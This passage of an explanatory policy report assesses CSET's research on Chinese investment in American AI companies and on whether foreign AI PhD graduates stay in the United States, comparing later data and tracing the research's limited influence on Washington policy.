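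A keyword search would therefore miss hundreds of Chinese companies, but this probably does not overturn the comparison with the United States. Some of the missing companies, such as the television maker Sichuan Changhong, fall outside the 2020 report's definition because they use AI without specializing in it. Arnold and colleagues also expected similar gaps in the American data. For China to have matched the United States in disclosed investment in 2019, the missing Chinese companies would have had to receive nearly $20 billion, more than three times what CSET found for all other Chinese companies, even if no American companies were missing.

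Hidden investors are a more serious problem. A Chinese investor who keeps a stake secret, or holds it through a foreign subsidiary, does not appear in the data as Chinese, and those trying to obtain sensitive technology have the most reason to hide. The 2 percent figure is therefore better evidence about ordinary Chinese investment than about covert efforts to acquire technology, which Arnold acknowledged were real.

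### Advice and use in Washington

Arnold's first piece of advice in his Brookings article was "Don't panic about China." He supported action against technology transfer but warned that officials who misjudged China's position might adopt rushed or overbroad policies. Because AI investment was also growing quickly in countries such as Israel, India and Japan, he recommended working with allies on trade, export controls and research. He also wanted the government to use subsidies, partnerships and regulation to support work that private investors neglected, including national security and AI safety.

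There is little record of officials using these findings. On December 8, 2020, Arnold discussed the report at a CSET event with Sarah Sewall, head of policy at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. The event shows that people close to government were interested in the report, but not that it changed a decision.

The closest policy proposal came from the NSCAI, which wanted investors to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) of every Chinese or Russian investment in an American AI company. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for security risks. Kagan and colleagues cited the proposal as background, so their brief cannot have prompted it. Advocates of the proposal could cite Kagan and colleagues' finding that 20 percent of leading startups had a Chinese investor, while opponents could cite the 2020 report's finding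 that disclosed Chinese investors joined only 2 percent of deals in 2019.

CSET's later data reached other analysts in Washington. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, lists the country tracker among the sources in its *Artificial Intelligence*. But Haag's Federal Reserve note uses investment figures from Stanford University and the OECD.

### The tracker and the latest figures

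CSET released the Country Activity Tracker in August 2022, according to the *Documentation* of the Emerging Technology Observatory, CSET's home for public data tools. The tracker took its investment data from Crunchbase alone and defined an AI company more broadly. A company qualified if CSET's keyword search found it, if Crunchbase tagged it as AI, or if it had at least one AI publication or patent in CSET's records. This added companies that the keyword search missed, but it also grouped established businesses that apply AI with startups developing it. The observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the dataset now behind the tracker, uses two criteria instead of three.

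The website Our World in Data republishes CSET's investment series. The earlier version, *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024), covered 2013 to 2023. The April 2026 update, *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), covers 2016 to 2025. Estimates for undisclosed deals typically make up about 40 percent of the total, and the amounts are in 2021 dollars. For these reasons, the new series is not directly comparable with the $25.2 billion and $5.4 billion in the 2020 report. Our World in Data also warns that a few very large deals can cause big swings from year to year.

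Another series, from Stanford's AI Index, suggests that the American lead has grown much larger. Tech Jack Solutions reports that in the 2026 edition American private investment was 23 times China's. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) explains that this series counts only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The ratio is therefore not strictly comparable with CSET's for 2019, but the difference in definitions is unlikely to account for most of the change.

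The OECD's figures, which Haag reproduces, show a much smaller gap. They put venture capital investment in AI startups from 2012 to 2024 at $598 billion in the United States and $276 billion in China, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. These totals include China's boom years. The gap also varies greatly by type of company. American startups making generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, raised $36.4 billion, while Chinese ones raised $2.8 billion. Startups providing computing power for AI raised $51.9 billion in the United States and $40.8 billion in China.

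Total venture investment in China has fallen sharply since 2021, but AI's share of it had risen to 20.5 percent by 2024, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026). PitchBook found that domestic investors, including companies and state-linked funds, now play a more central role in keeping deals going. Some of the investment in China that these series count as private may therefore be public money.

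## Do foreign AI graduates stay in the United States, and did Washington act on the answer?

American officials who worried about Chinese stakes in startups also worried about Chinese students. In 2018 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit reported that "nearly all" Chinese graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) left the United States after graduating, and that this amounted to unintentional violations of export control law. A Senate report cited figures from China's Ministry of Education, which counted eight students returning for every ten who went abroad in 2018, up from one for every ten in the early 2000s.

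Remco Zwetsloot, who led much of CSET's work on talent, responded to both reports in a Good Authority article about his team's findings, *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?* The Pentagon's claim was wrong. The ministry's figures covered Chinese students in every country, degree and subject, and nobody had documented how officials compiled them. They also compared the people who returned in a given year with those who left that year, who are mostly different people, so the ratio does not show what share of students stayed abroad.

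### One hundred graduates

CSET studied this question in *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, by Zwetsloot, James Dunham, Zachary Arnold and Tina Huang. The team searched doctoral dissertations for about a hundred AI keywords, such as "random forest" and "autonomous vehicles", and removed false matches by hand. It used public records to trace the careers of about 2,000 of the 2014–2018 graduates from the twenty American universities that U.S. News & World Report ranked highest for AI.

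According to CSET, of every 100 international students who finish an AI PhD at one of these universities, about 90 take a job in the United States, and more than 80 are still there five years later. Of the fewer than 20 who leave, less than a fifth, or fewer than four people, go to China. Most of the others go to American allies and partners such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea.

Chinese graduates were more likely than most to stay in the United States. About 91 percent were still there after five years, a figure that Foreign Policy called "astonishing", compared with around 75 percent of Europeans. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) reused CSET's career data, and in its version of the data about 38 of every 100 international graduates had taken their first degree in China. If 9 percent of those graduates left, at most three or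 four of every 100 international graduates would have returned to China.

CSET found no sign of a recent decline in the share who stayed. About 90 percent of the 2018 graduates stayed for their first job, much the same as in 2014. The team also analyzed 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals and reported that about 70 percent of the immigrants AI companies sponsored for permanent residency had studied at American universities. So universities were the main route into the country for foreign AI workers.

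### How far the finding reaches

The five-year figure is based on only some of the 2,000 histories, because CSET published in December 2019, when only those who had graduated in 2014 could have been out for five full years. For longer periods, CSET relied on older studies of wider fields. One of these, which Zwetsloot and colleagues cited in their September 2019 workforce paper, found that about 75 percent of foreign students who earned doctorates in computer science and engineering stayed at least ten years.

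Public career records may also miss people who leave. CSET later counted nearly 3,500 AI dissertations from the same universities and years, so the 2,000 histories probably cover little more than half of the graduates. Someone who returns to China has less reason to keep a LinkedIn profile, and the workforce paper warned that LinkedIn undercounts AI workers there. Missing these people would make the stay rate look too high. The National Science Foundation's survey of new PhDs, which more than 90 percent of graduates answer, is a partial check. It also found that about nine in ten Chinese computer scientists planned to stay, but it asks about the year after graduation, so it cannot confirm what happened later.

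A larger gap is that no survey followed international master's graduates. American universities were producing about 44,000 of them a year in AI-related fields and only 3,000 PhDs. Zwetsloot acknowledged that the stay rate for master's graduates could well differ from that for PhDs. O'Brien (2024), writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, estimated that half of international master's graduates in all fields stay in the country long-term, compared with three-quarters of PhDs and fewer than one in five bachelor's graduates.

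If half of the AI master's graduates left as well, that would be 22,000 people a year, compared with about 600 PhDs, and the stay rate for the two groups together would be about 52 percent. The true rate for AI is probably higher, since STEM graduates can work in the United States on a student visa for longer than other graduates. Still, the "more than 80 percent" figure describes PhD graduates, and would greatly overstate the stay rate for foreign AI students in general.

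### The other talent papers

Two earlier papers, both from September 2019, provided background. Zwetsloot and colleagues reported that 59 percent of computer scientists with PhDs working in the United States were born abroad, and that estimates of the world's AI workforce ranged from 22,000 to more than 700,000, depending on who counted as an expert. CSET's companion paper, *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, reported that American technology companies and laboratories with active AI programs recruited several thousand noncitizens a year on temporary visas and sponsored several thousand more for permanent residency (green cards).

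In April 2020 Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham (2020), in *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates*, used the National Science Foundation's survey to compare countries over time. These are the shares of STEM PhDs who said they intended to live in the United States in the year after graduation:

| Country of origin | 2000–2005 | 2006–2011 | 2012–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
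| China | 95% | 91% | 87% |
| India | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Iran | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| South Korea | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| European Union | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Canada | 72% | 72% | 76% |

Stay rates declined most clearly among Chinese graduates, though most of the decline came before 2010 and their rate was still far above that of Europeans. Nearly 95 percent of Chinese computer science graduates from 2016 and 2017 intended to stay. The figure was 90 percent in partial returns for 2018, which might reflect the start of a decline or the missing answers.

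CSET also surveyed AI PhDs, including Americans. It emailed 2,325 of them, and 254 completed the survey, a response rate of 11 percent. In June 2020, Aiken and colleagues reported that respondents preferred academia and large companies, and that only 31 percent would consider working for government. Academics were overrepresented, making up 54 percent of respondents compared with 34 percent of the people in CSET's career data.

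The September 2020 paper drew on the same survey. Aiken and colleagues found that 60 percent of noncitizen respondents working in the United States had significant difficulties with its immigration system, while 12 percent of those working as noncitizens in other countries had such difficulties with the system there. Of the 43 respondents who had left the United States, 60 percent called job opportunities abroad extremely relevant to their decision and 57 percent said the same of family obligations, but only a third, about 14 people, said it of the immigration system.

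Aiken and colleagues noted that 83 percent of survey respondents worked in the United States, in line with the career data, but that figure includes American citizens. Of the 108 noncitizens, 76, or 70 percent, worked there. The sample is too small and too academic to overturn the career data's stay rate of more than 80 percent, but it gives some reason to suspect that rate is too high.

CSET found that 66 percent of the 50 American companies on Forbes' 2019 list of promising AI startups had at least one immigrant founder, according to *High-Skilled Immigration* from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favors more skilled immigration. The immigrant share of all founders would be lower, because a company with several founders counts if just one is an immigrant. CSET's *Immigration Policy and the Global Competition for AI Talent* (Huang and Arnold, 2020) compared American policy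 with that of other countries and argued that training more Americans would not meet the immediate demand.

### Have they stayed since?

CSET's data end before the pandemic and before the worst of the tension between the United States and China. In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a follow-up, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). It started from a sample of researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere.

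This is good evidence that established researchers did not leave in large numbers. The figure differs slightly from a graduate stay rate because the sample included people who had already settled in the country and left out anyone who had gone home before 2019. The count also gives every departure equal weight, though one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, and has raised more than a billion dollars for it.

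The evidence on longer stays is less favorable to CSET. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked PhD dissertations from 1980 to 2019 to the graduates' later publications and used the addresses on those publications to infer where they lived. About 10 percent of STEM graduates had left the United States after five years and 25 percent after fifteen. Among AI graduates, between 20 and 30 percent had left after fifteen years.

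These percentages include Americans, who made up more than half of the graduates. The share who had left after fifteen years was about half the foreign share of each graduating class, so if nearly all the leavers were foreign, about half of the foreign scientists in the sample had left by then. CSET had written that stay rates were likely to remain high after the fifth year, which now looks too optimistic for scientists in general. AI may be different, because Shvadron and colleagues could follow only people with at least five publications. Most AI PhDs join companies, and those who stop publishing drop out of the data.

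A 2022 CSET study found a higher figure, with 77 percent of international STEM PhD graduates from 2000 to 2015 still in the United States in February 2017, according to an article that CSET reposted from The Register. Many had graduated only a few years earlier, and the government survey behind the study gets fewer replies from graduates who live abroad, which pushes the rate up.

The United States still gets some benefit from these scientists' work after they leave. American patent holders account for about 70 percent of the world's patent citations to work the scientists published before leaving, and about 50 percent of citations to work they published afterward. The new home country's share rises from 2 to 10 percent.

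Stay rates exclude people who never came to the United States. In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of researchers named on five papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American investors in January 2025. Of the 201 researchers with known affiliations, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point had an American affiliation. Only nine of the 49 had spent five years or longer in the United States, so few are likely to have earned a doctorate there. Zegart and Johnston described the United States as an incubator for talent that returns to China, but most of the DeepSeek researchers had no known American affiliation.

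A Chinese company's staff list shows that China can build a leading laboratory mostly from people trained in China. It cannot show how many Chinese researchers leave the United States, because most people on it will have stayed in China or returned. Sheehan and Zhuang found related signs of China's strength at NeurIPS, where Chinese institutions' share of the leading researchers sampled rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022. The United States could keep nearly every Chinese student it trains and still lose ground if fewer of the best ones apply.

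### The security objection

The Defense Innovation Unit was wrong about how many Chinese graduates leave, but its worry does not depend on that number. AI has military uses, and a few well-placed people can take a lot of knowledge home. Graduates who stay in the United States can also pass information to China, and a high stay rate does not show how often that happens.

CSET accepted that such concerns were legitimate but argued against broad restrictions. It proposed an interagency task force, closer work with allies, more use of public sources to expose how technology leaks, and a disclosure law for foreign recruitment programs, modeled on the law that requires foreign governments' lobbyists to register. In *China's Approach to Tech Talent*, Zwetsloot added that Chinese officials saw America's ability to keep Chinese talent as a serious obstacle to their plans. He put diplomacy with allies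 first because he thought restrictions by the United States alone would generally fail.

CSET's argument against blanket limits is stronger than the argument for them. By its figures, if the United States turned away 100 Chinese doctoral students to stop nine from leaving, it would lose about 91 researchers who would have stayed for at least five years. General suspicion also does harm. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a series of prominent indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed, and a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them. The case for CSET's targeted measures is less well supported, because its career data cannot show how much technology leaks or whether a task force or a disclosure law would reduce it.

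### What Washington did with it

The December 2019 report recommended several changes to immigration law. One was to write Optional Practical Training (OPT) into statute. OPT, which then existed only by regulation, lets international graduates work on their student visas, for up to three years in STEM fields. The report also recommended creating a visa for entrepreneurs and ending numerical caps on green cards for graduates in demand. By one estimate that CSET cited, an Indian with an AI PhD could expect to wait around 50 years for a green card.

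Graduates were already staying, but CSET argued that past rates were a poor guide because the obstacles were growing while other countries were making it easier to move there. Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of 87 out of 100 suggests that retention held up better than CSET feared, at least among top researchers. Immigration rules can still do harm when graduates stay. CSET found that fewer than 20 percent of international graduates who went into business worked at small companies, compared with more than 40 percent of Americans, and it blamed the cost and delay of sponsoring visas.

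In 2019 the White House already planned to give more of the existing visas to skilled workers. Zwetsloot told Axios (*A threat to American AI talent*, 2019) that raising the caps would do far more than reallocating too few visas. He was more worried about OPT, which opponents were challenging in court and the Trump administration wanted to cut back. OPT survived, though nothing connects its survival to CSET. Fry and Glennon's paper, revised in March 2026, still describes OPT as open to STEM graduates for three years.

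If CSET's work influenced Washington, it was most likely through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), on which CSET's director sat. The commission's final report of March 2021 made "winning the AI talent competition" the first pillar of its strategy, according to CSET's *AI Commission Immigrants Key to America's Tech Competitiveness*. It proposed green cards for all foreigners who earn STEM doctorates at accredited American universities and pass vetting, and more employment-based green cards overall. *Starved for Talent*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, describes the commission's proposed National Security Immigration Act, which would have removed the green card caps for certain technical talent. To increase American talent as well, NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* (2021) called for a second National Defense Education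 Act. The first, passed under Eisenhower, helped more Americans through college and trained more mathematics and science teachers.

Congress did not enact the green card proposals. Neufeld wrote in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* (2025) that the law on permanent residency had barely changed since 1990. The government still issued only 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, and most went to workers' spouses and children. In December 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* still called for a faster route to green cards for foreign STEM graduates.

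CSET said the NSCAI had cited its research, and the commission's proposal to lift caps closely resembles one of CSET's. The commission therefore very likely knew CSET's findings, but this doesn't show that the findings led to its proposals. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, was also complaining that immigration rules drove graduates away, and technology companies had for years wanted more visas. CSET probably gave the commission better evidence for a position that many of its members would have taken anyway.

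The research has outlasted the legislative effort. Shvadron and colleagues describe CSET's studies of stay rates as among the closest to their own, and Fry and Glennon based their analysis on 1,757 of CSET's career histories. The Institute for Progress still uses the count of startup founders. In March 2026 its researcher Jeremy Neufeld made much the same case to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, testifying that more than 70 percent of the immigrant founders of top American AI startups had first come to the country on student visas (Neufeld 2026).
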